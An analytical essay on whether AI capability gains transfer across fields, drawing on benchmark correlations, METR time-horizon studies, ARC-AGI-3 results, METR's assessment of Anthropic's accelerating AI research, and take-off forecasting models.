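
predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

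A single number per model fits the results well, which it would not do if fields had little to do with each other. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, which means that two benchmarks usually put the models in a similar order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so sharing a category made little difference. These correlations partly reflect general improvement over time, since some of the benchmarks cover models released years apart.

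### What the general factor leaves out

After Krakauer subtracted the first component, contest mathematics and science were still positively correlated, as were arithmetic and programming. Most other pairs were negatively correlated, and the average correlation over all pairs was −0.24. He interprets this as a sign of specialised abilities hidden beneath the general one. The two positive pairs may well be evidence of that, but the subtraction alone would produce an average of about −0.25. The first component weights the five tests almost equally, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a high remainder on one test forces low ones elsewhere.

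Krakauer also reports that the general factor has weakened. On four of the tests, its share fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four released after September 2024. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. Newer models also score close to the maximum on some of these tests, and the small remaining differences may be mostly noise.

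In Epoch AI's own data, one component explained about half of the variation in benchmark scores, and a second was only borderline significant. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the second as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models were unexceptional at the hardest mathematics. This pattern suggests that skill at coding does not carry over fully to mathematics.

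According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models still do better on software engineering than their general index predicts. In mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general index, whereas earlier models had larger gaps. Anthropic may have trained its newer models harder on mathematics, or their gains in other fields may have carried over, and the scores fit both explanations.

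The number of factors researchers find also depends on which tests they include. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that one study of language models found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) while another found only one. Written tests alone can't reveal a separate factor for a skill such as calming a frightened patient.

Epoch AI has separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but they cannot show whether some fields improve faster than others. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can show that one company's models are relatively strong in a field, but not that the whole industry has improved faster there.

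### Longer tasks in some fields than in others

Such differences can be measured with the time horizon, a metric used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person two hours. METR first applied it to software and AI research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) extended it to other fields, mostly by reusing public scores from nine benchmarks and estimating how long the tasks take people.

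For a task that takes people a time t, a model with time horizon h has the following chance of success, leaving aside lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t/h)))

Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. On METR's own software tasks, β averages about 0.6, so that factor is about 1.8. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would complete about 35% of 200-minute tasks and about 80% of 20-minute tasks.

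In software, contest mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at similar rates. If one field has a horizon of 100 minutes, another has two minutes, and both double every four months, the second field's horizon will always be 50 times shorter. It will also stay about two years behind, because growing from two minutes to 100 takes between five and six doublings.

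Self-driving improved much more slowly. METR measured Tesla's driver-assistance system with a different method and found a doubling time of about 20 months. At that rate, a horizon slightly more than doubles in two years, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. But this is weak evidence against transfer, because Tesla's system is not one of the language models that improved at software. Those models' new skills could not directly improve it, although advances in AI methods could.

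The measure makes little sense for some tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Long videos are evidently not much harder than short ones, perhaps because questions about either take a similar number of steps to answer.

METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it warns that the estimates for single benchmarks are noisy. For some benchmarks, it had only overall scores and had to assume that β was 0.6. The choice of benchmarks may also favour fields where progress is fast. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and people may design benchmarks for fields where they expect models to improve soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are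 mostly absent from the benchmarks.

METR doesn't appear to have repeated its 2025 comparison. In September 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still referred readers to that work, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) uses the 2025 figures for computer use. By then the longest time horizons in software had passed ten hours, and METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It is unclear whether the gap between software and computer use has narrowed.

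Newer work gives some reason to doubt that the software trend applies everywhere. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) compares the time people need for computer-use tasks with how hard those tasks are for agents. Of the tasks that are hard for people, 76.3% are also hard for agents, but so are 44.4% of the tasks that people find easy. Agents often fail the easy tasks because of what they have to see and click, which a longer horizon on programming tasks wouldn't necessarily fix. *Think Fast* (2026) measures horizons on tasks from a wider range of fields, for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. These horizons double every 373 days, compared with 182 days for METR's software agents. Since both the tasks and the working conditions differ, the slower growth may have little to do with the range of fields. The results for individual fields suggest that growth rates vary, but these results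 are noisy.

### Unfamiliar games

All these benchmarks cover subjects that may have appeared in the models' training data. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that such tests measure skill rather than intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, which is close to learning transfer. By this definition, if two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a game equally well, but one needs a hundred practice games and the other a million, the first is more intelligent.

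Chollet's ARC benchmarks try to measure this efficiency. In the third, ARC-AGI-3, an AI agent gets no instructions and has to explore an unfamiliar game, work out its rules and goal, and plan effective actions (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, 2026). When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions.

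ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who took the test. Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. This suggests that it did more than recall familiar games.

The harness greatly affects the score. Under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse past work. With this harness, Astra scored 99.9%. It scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

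An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% with the Standard harness. This puzzled its developers, because Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history tripled the score. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Much of its apparent weakness at unfamiliar games came from losing what it had already worked out.

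Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions, so the harness can't explain the whole rise. Language models can learn an unfamiliar game without instructions, and these scores are the best evidence from released models that an improved system can learn faster in a setting it hasn't seen before.

The result is evidence of learning transfer, because the test gives the model experience of each game and scores how it uses that experience. It is weaker evidence of skill on first contact. Experience in these games is also quick and easy to get, as it is in most software. Astra's method of writing compact rules would be less useful on a farm than in these games, where a computer program enforces even unfamiliar rules exactly.

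It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games were. ARC Prize scores models on games that it doesn't publish, but the format has been public since March, and a developer could invent thousands of similar games for practice. Baxter's theorem suggests that a model trained this way would learn new games of that kind faster, but gives much less reason to expect faster learning of anything else. The scores don't show whether OpenAI did this. Even if it did, learning to explore new games is more widely useful than learning the rules of chess.

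### Paying for each skill separately

The same doubt applies to every score in this comparison, because AI companies buy or build reinforcement-learning environments for one kind of work after another. Epoch AI imagines two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark results. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies success at very different tasks, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on each separately.

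Scores in different fields can rise together even if training in one field doesn't help with the others. Suppose a company's first model scores 20 in law and 30 in programming, its second scores 40 and 50, and its third scores 60 and 70. The correlation between the law and programming scores is 1, but the company may have hired lawyers to write the legal exercises and programmers to write the coding ones, and neither set may have helped with the other subject. Removing the trend over time, as Krakauer did, wouldn't fully solve the problem. A company with more money can buy more training in every subject, so its models would still lead in all of them among models released in the same month.

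Epoch AI takes the weaknesses of Claude models as slight evidence for the contingent world. It considers the industry's heavy investment in specialised data, including reinforcement-learning environments for particular industries, stronger evidence. The argument from investment resembles Reed's argument from Mechanize's patches, and both are open to the objection that direct practice may be cheaper than waiting for general improvement.

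Mechanize describes an environment as roughly a week's work for one engineer. If a profession needed a thousand environments, building them would take one engineer about 20 years, or a team of 50 a few months. Covering 500 professions would take about 10,000 engineer-years. A large company might be able to afford this, but the project would be enormous and need continued funding. Epoch AI therefore expects abilities in the contingent world to keep improving quite generally, but only while growth and investment continue to fund the work.

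Gains would probably still spread unevenly. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a rule proposed by Jason Wei, an AI researcher, that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the result is to verify. This fits METR's finding that programming and contest mathematics were far ahead of computer use, although difficulty with seeing and clicking would explain that too. The rule also implies that spending alone may not produce equal progress in fields such as management, where people disagree about what a good result is.

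One reply is that AI can build the environments itself, as the systems in *Absolute Zero* and *RSIAgent* set their own exercises. If automated researchers could do in an hour what takes an engineer a week, a company could cover hundreds of professions in the time it now needs for a few. The contingent world would then look much like the deep one to a customer, and forecasts of a fast take-off would not depend on skills transferring. However, the exercises in both papers were all in software. Automating the engineering helps less where the results take a lot of time or money to check, as they would for a system practising how to manage people.

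### Telling the two explanations apart

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that models weren't trained on, then checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. If they do, that supports the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't tell what is unusual. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also tend to attract attention, which would make failures to generalise look more common than they are.

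Developers could use records they already have to better judge whether a model's gains in a field came from training on that field. A company knows when it first trained a model on accounting exercises and how its earlier models scored. If the scores rose steadily before the first exercises were added, something else was improving them. If they stayed flat for a year and then jumped when the exercises were added, the exercises probably caused the gain. One such history could mislead, since more accounting textbooks might have entered the general training text at the same time, but coincidences like that would be unlikely to explain the histories of fifty professions.

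In a more direct experiment, the company would train two copies of a large model in the same way, except that one would get no accounting exercises. It would then compare them on accounting tasks that neither had seen. A small difference would mean that practice in other fields had produced most of the improvement in accounting. The company could also count how many accounting exercises the copy trained without them needed to catch up, and repeat the count with each new generation of models. If the number fell from 10,000 to 1,000 to 100, transfer between fields would be growing, even if every profession still needed some practice of its own.

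## Whether gains in coding carry over to the rest of AI research

AI research requires several different skills. Researchers choose a question, design experiments, write and run code, and judge what the results mean. AI has improved quickly at writing code, but if that progress doesn't carry over to the other kinds of work, the self-improvement loop may slow down inside AI companies before it has much effect on fields such as law or farming.

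Faster coding helps research even if no skill carries over, because it leaves people more time for everything else. Suppose coding takes up a share c of researchers' time and becomes s times faster, while the rest of the work takes as long as before. Then

speed-up of research = 1 / ((1 − c) + c / s)

If coding takes half of research time and becomes eight times faster, research becomes about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed of research, and any further gain would have to come from speeding up the other work.

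### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR has taken the most detailed outside look at the pace of a whole company, examining Anthropic's AI R&D from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic invited METR to do so, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

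The investigators saw scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and staff surveys, and they held about 15 interviews. Their main public measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

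METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considers that number very uncertain. The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Training compute is only one of those inputs, so their finding could be compatible with METR's view of compute, but it is harder to reconcile with the 80% estimate. Naam adds that Anthropic had been behind its competitors and was partly catching up, and METR accepts that unusually slow growth in the earlier period may have inflated its estimate.

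Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. Those using its most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers, which came partly from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence. In May it had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. People may also use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who makes 12 charts in the time one used to take is 12 times as productive at making charts, but may have needed only two of them.

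Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret even the full evidence.

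The phrase "well-specified tasks" matters most for the question of transfer. The AECI covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and METR is even less certain how the acceleration affects broader and vaguer ones, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's report. METR's estimate also doesn't show which parts of the research got faster. If coding had been half of the researchers' work, making it instant would double what they get done. But progress also depends on computing power, so doubling its pace probably requires researchers to get more than twice as much done. If METR is right about AI's contribution, either coding was well over half of their work or AI has also sped up some of the rest.

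### Why Anthropic's own figures were lower

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had reached a more cautious conclusion in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document it published with the model in September. It found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Most of the difference between this conclusion and METR's comes from the data and definitions they used.

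According to Mowshowitz, the Opus 5.5 card gave an estimate of at least 1.5. The Haiku 5.5 card gave about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than Haiku's because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Three of these finished training, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, so the last of the three probably finished too late to be included in its card's estimate.

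METR's factor of two also includes acceleration from causes other than AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8, not two. And one high reading in October doesn't show that the higher pace is "sustained."

The two assessments are therefore fairly consistent on the facts, but they may differ on what follows from them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, thinks Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands. The public evidence can't settle whether AI alone has doubled the pace, because the plausible speedup ranges from 1.3 to 3 times.

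### Eight times as much code

Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions, this increase means coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual Anthropic researcher gets done. Kwa presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

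One commenter pointed out that if work other than coding had taken half of researchers' time, and each piece of code still needed as much of that work as before, researchers could at most have doubled their output of useful code. An eightfold increase would then mean either that a lot of the new code isn't very useful or that people have found ways to use code in place of other work.

The second possibility matters because it lets gains in coding make up for a lack of judgement. Suppose one idea in twenty works. A researcher who can test eight times as many ideas will find eight times as many good ones without getting better at choosing them. Another participant in the discussion said that this happens in product development, where about the same share of teams' ideas turn out to be good as before, but teams test more of them at a lower cost.

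There is some sign at OpenAI that coding agents help researchers run more experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record there in August 2026. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with greater use of Codex, its coding agent, but also that its computing power had grown significantly. Researchers can test every idea only while each test takes little time and computing power. If each of twenty ideas needs a month on thousands of processors, a company can't try them all, and someone has to judge which ones to leave out.

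### Work that AI leads and work that needs help

Anthropic is one of two companies that have published figures on how much research their agents do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it introduced an R&D Automation Index. The share of its AI R&D that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made this rating, and the people who worked on a project may disagree about who led it.

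The share of tasks led by agents can also rise without people handing over any of their old work. Suppose that researchers lead 100 tasks, and that cheap agents then make another 35 small tasks worth doing, which the agents lead. If the index counts all tasks equally, agents now lead 26% of them, although the researchers still lead the same 100. METR's interviewees said that AI was accelerating research mainly by helping people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

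OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, measured success rates generally rose in several difficulty categories during 2026. But people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

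Naam concluded from the monthly figures for January to July that performance without human help had been flat. OpenAI then published a longer series using a revised method, and in November Naam described slow growth between June and October, well below what influential forecasts had implied. By his calculation, OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, a figure that includes an upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The equivalent at Google is about nine minutes. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

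Part of that gap comes from whose time the researchers measure. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even after dividing by ten, the benchmark estimate would be more than three times too long. Real assignments are messier than benchmark tasks, so agents apparently lose some of their measured coding ability even when they move to real technical work in the same company.

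The flat stretch is harder to interpret because OpenAI also found that researchers were changing what they used agents for. If researchers gave agents clearly defined four-hour jobs in January and vague four-hour jobs in July, the agents would have improved even though their success rate stayed the same. OpenAI could test this by giving its newest agents the January jobs.

### Two unpublished papers

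Such figures mix many kinds of task. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. They argue that earlier tests either use narrow tasks with checkable answers, which leaves out open-ended research, or submit AI-written papers to blind peer review, where reviewers have too much to read and verdicts depend heavily on luck.

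They therefore devised what they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central research question of a good unpublished paper, so the agent can't look up the answer. The researchers who wrote the paper, and have spent a long time on the same question, then grade the agent's work.

Kirgis and colleagues did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question, and the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

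Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail. If agents succeeded half the time, they would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. If the two cases were random draws, the failures would be strong evidence only against success rates above about 78%. But the papers were not a random sample, and authors may judge an answer harshly when it differs from their own. It would also help to know how well human researchers new to the questions would have done in six days.

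The study is more informative about whether engineering skill carries over to the rest of research. In both cases, the same agent finished the engineering but failed to answer the research question on the same project, so a lack of coding skill or computer access can't easily explain the failure. The study shows that an agent can do one part of research without help and still fail to produce a useful answer. It doesn't show that the gap is permanent, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

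### Engineering and judgement

The other evidence shows a similar division. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases of AI R&D: choosing directions, designing approaches, building code, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. Help Net Security reports that agent use grew across the stages of research between January and August, and that agents took over some troubleshooting from internal support teams, but that they were still rarely used for high-level planning. Part of the reason may be that people prefer to choose their own research questions, even when an agent could do it.

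Preference can't explain the results of METR's tests, though. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, when progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they did significantly worse when they had to use strategic judgement. McCandlish, summarising the November assessment, said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

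Models have improved at writing code, fixing it and running experiments over the same period. They have probably also improved at choosing what to investigate and judging whether an answer is good, since newer models are better at most things, but these skills have lagged behind. The skills that improved together are the ones whose results a program can quickly check, so models may have improved at each by practising it directly. Testing this would require comparing how well two models choose research questions, when the only difference between them is that one had extra training in coding. Nobody has published such a comparison.

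METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about these limits several times and isn't confident. A shortage of good judgement could show up in METR's assessment only indirectly, as slower progress on algorithms. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

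That would make even a small gain in judgement very valuable. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and now takes almost none, speeding it up further would achieve very little. But if AI made the remaining work one and a half times as fast, research would go from twice its original speed to three times.

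## What take-off models assume about transfer

A take-off model uses guesses about AI research to forecast dates. Most of its equations describe the feedback loop inside an AI company, including how much AI speeds up research and how much harder each further improvement is to find. To forecast superintelligence, the modeller must also choose a number for how far gains in AI research carry over to everything else.

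### Half a jump

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) accompanied AI 2027, a scenario about a fictional company that automates its own research. The forecast has four milestones. A superhuman coder does the work of the best human coder, but faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all AI research, and a superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at it than any person. Artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

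For each step, *AI 2027* estimates how long human researchers would need without AI help or extra computing power, and then how much AI would speed them up. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gives the example of a step that would take people three years. With AI that makes research five times as fast, it would take three fifths of a year.

| Step | Years for people alone (median) | Speed-up when the step begins | Forecast time (median) |
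|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 | 0.16 years |

Only the last step goes beyond AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure it in "jumps", where one jump is the distance from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. They allow a bit less than one jump for the higher standard set by the final milestone, and about half a jump for extending the system's ability from AI research to every other cognitive task. They reason that many of the skills of an AI that is extremely good at AI research will transfer, especially if developers train it in environments designed to teach general skills. They offer no measurement of this transfer, and the training they describe could include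 tasks outside AI research.

Their formula shows how much the half jump matters. In their middle case, 15 years' worth of human research has gone into AI by the time of the superhuman researcher. Each jump multiplies the total by 2.25, so the superintelligent researcher arrives at 33.75 years. A further j jumps then take

years for people alone = 33.75 × (2.25^j − 1)

The table below sets the first part of j at 0.75 and varies the part that represents transfer. The speed-up rises from 250 to 2,000 during the step, as in the original forecast.

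| Jumps from AI research to all other cognitive tasks | Years for people alone | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (everything transfers) | 28 | 17 days |
| 0.5 (the published judgement) | 59 | 36 days |
| 2 | 280 | 6 months |
| 5 | 3,500 | 6 years |

These are single calculations with middle values. The published median of 95 years comes from a simulation that also raises the total from 1.25 to 1.5 jumps. The simulation's 80% range is 2.4 years to a million years.

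Making the transfer step four times as large turns five weeks into six months, which is still a fast take-off. The forecast stays short because it treats every missing skill as AI research not yet done, and by this stage AI does research hundreds of times faster than people. That measure doesn't suit some skills. If the system lacks three seasons' experience of a new crop, dividing three years by 250 gives about four days, but wheat can't grow that fast. The choice of unit therefore matters more than the choice of half a jump.

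Kokotajlo and Lifland are more doubtful about transfer inside the AI company. They give only a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already match the best researchers, perhaps because its skills generalise. They give a 55% chance that its training will have left out some necessary skills and that developers will have to build new environments to teach them. In the remaining 30% of cases, the gap is a scientific problem. In the table, the later move to all other fields adds 31 years of human research, compared with four for the move from coding to research, but by then AI has made research much faster.

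### Three months to prepare

The AI Futures Project, where both men work, replaced this model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) begins with an automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff. The superhuman AI researcher also has "research taste", the ability to choose research directions and experiments and to learn from the results. A new milestone between the superintelligent researcher and superintelligence is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

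To reach that milestone, an AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The preparation time makes this less demanding than it sounds. In three months, an AI could read an insurer's files and talk to many of its customers. Learning transfer would therefore be enough for many of these jobs, and the AI never has to do well at work it has no experience of. Most farm work isn't remote, so a system could reach the milestone without any experience of it.

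The team still relies on judgement for this milestone, and says that the translation from AI research ability to general ability is "very rough". According to a reader who discussed the model with two of the team, the parameter responsible for this translation is the number of jumps the AI must make beyond the superhuman researcher, each as large as the gap between a median and a top human. The reader lists it among several parameters that could extend the time from automated coder to superintelligence beyond six and a half years. With Lifland's settings, the middle simulation takes five years.

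The model also favours transfer by simplifying ability to a single scale, effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team converts this into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was then at 161 and rising by 15 points a year. Like Bostrom's formula, a single scale can't represent gains in only one field. The team itself says that treating training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

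The other simplification is the model's implicit assumption that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. If AI doubled the pace of discoveries about algorithms, useful farm records would also have to improve twice as fast. Lifland thinks that modeling data properly would push back his date for the automated coder a little. After that date, he expects faster progress than the model predicts, mainly because AI could also automate chip production and the wider economy. Yet data are easiest to get in coding, so a shortage would probably matter more later.

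Assumptions about other fields even affect the speed of the loop. Lifland told AXRP that his team estimates how quickly AI will improve at research taste from how quickly it has passed through the human range in other domains. The domains where AI has already passed through that range are likely to be the ones where it learns fastest, though they may still provide the best evidence available. The estimate matters a lot. In the December 2025 version, with median settings and improvements in taste alone, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last, while in 38% of simulations the doublings got faster. The 2026 update mentions preliminary results that put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts at research taste, though only on tasks with verifiable answers.

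METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) combines research taste and software engineering into one skill. For that reason, its author claims to predict only when AI will automate AI research, not what happens afterwards.

### How much compute replaces a skill

In Tom Davidson's 2023 take-off model, AI can do a larger share of tasks as effective compute grows. The model's crucial quantity is the gap between the effective compute needed for AI to do 20% of tasks and the amount needed for 100%. As AI does more of the research, software becomes more efficient, which raises effective compute and lets AI do more tasks.

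Transfer affects the gap in training compute between AI that can do 20% of jobs and human-level AI. If the abilities needed for easy jobs also cover most of what hard jobs require, the gap is narrow. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains how Davidson bounded it. Training a model like GPT-4 takes about 10²⁴ operations, and an earlier median estimate for human-level AI was 10³⁵. The requirement for AI that can do 20% of jobs must fall between the two. GPT-4 seemed far from that level, so Davidson subtracted three orders of magnitude from the difference, leaving a gap of at most about nine. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, AI would cross a gap of two orders of magnitude in two years and a gap of nine orders in nine years.

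This method assumes that enough effective compute will close the gap, however wide it is. Toby Ord, whose paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions analyses such models, doubts this because even with unlimited effective compute, current designs and training environments might not succeed in fields where no program can rate the results. For example, an AI could write a billion condolence letters without learning which one would comfort a particular widow.

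Davidson's later work with Tom Houlden concentrates on the loop. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates r, roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. If AI does the research and the number of chips stays fixed, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Forethought's median for r is 1.2, so each doubling would take about 89% as long as the last. At 0.4, the bottom of its range, each would take 2.8 times as long, and at the top, 3.6, only 61%. It also estimates that software could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before reaching effective limits.

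Efficiency is worth measuring, but Ord notes that models of this type describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. A company whose software becomes a thousand times as efficient can run a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips, but they may all lack the same skills. Using computing power more efficiently also differs from using data more efficiently. A system that can learn from a set of farm records with a thousandth of the computing power doesn't necessarily learn any more from them.

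Kokotajlo and Lifland object that such measures miss new abilities. Researchers usually measure efficiency by how little compute today's methods need to match an old system, but old methods might never match today's systems, however much compute they used. Similarly, they think the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. Davidson doubles r to allow for this, but they think the adjustment is too small. If they are right, the loop is stronger than efficiency figures suggest. But the Carlsen example concerns one game, and an AI could likewise become incomparably better at AI research without getting better at anything else.

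### Why AI research might come first

Some forecasters expect AI to become broadly capable before it automates AI research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, that AI research needs such a wide range of abilities that AI might automate it only after most other labour. Epoch AI's GATE model reflects a similar view of AI's value and puts more weight on automating the economy than on automating research.

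Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that AI research takes a broad set of abilities, and that these would transfer. They still expect AI companies to automate it early, because the incentives are strong, the data are easy to get and the work is mostly cognitive. These positions are compatible, but they support different expectations about transfer. If AI research needs most of the abilities that other jobs need, a system that can do it will be broadly competent and probably hard to build. But if companies can build the system early because coding data are plentiful and programs can check the results, its success depends partly on conditions that most other jobs don't share. The more it depends on those conditions, the less its early arrival suggests that it would be competent at other jobs.

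### What the loop can test

Ord's main result concerns generation time, the time taken by one pass through the feedback loop. He illustrates its importance with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, in which computers design faster computers. If the first doubling in speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than six months, only four fit.

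Ord puts the generation time at seconds for improving the code around a model, months for designing better pretraining, and decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the rest of the system stays the same. The 2026 update from the AI Futures Project includes the time needed to retrain a model, which makes very fast take-offs less likely. Running more copies of an AI may not avoid these delays. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report which finds that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated R&D.

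The faster the loop runs, the fewer domains can directly shape what it produces, and the models don't represent this. A company that kept a new generation only if it had run a farm well for a full season could complete the loop about once a year. To complete it every week, the company would have to judge each generation by tests that take less than a week, such as programming problems. Farming would then play no part in choosing the successor, so gains in farming would depend entirely on transfer.

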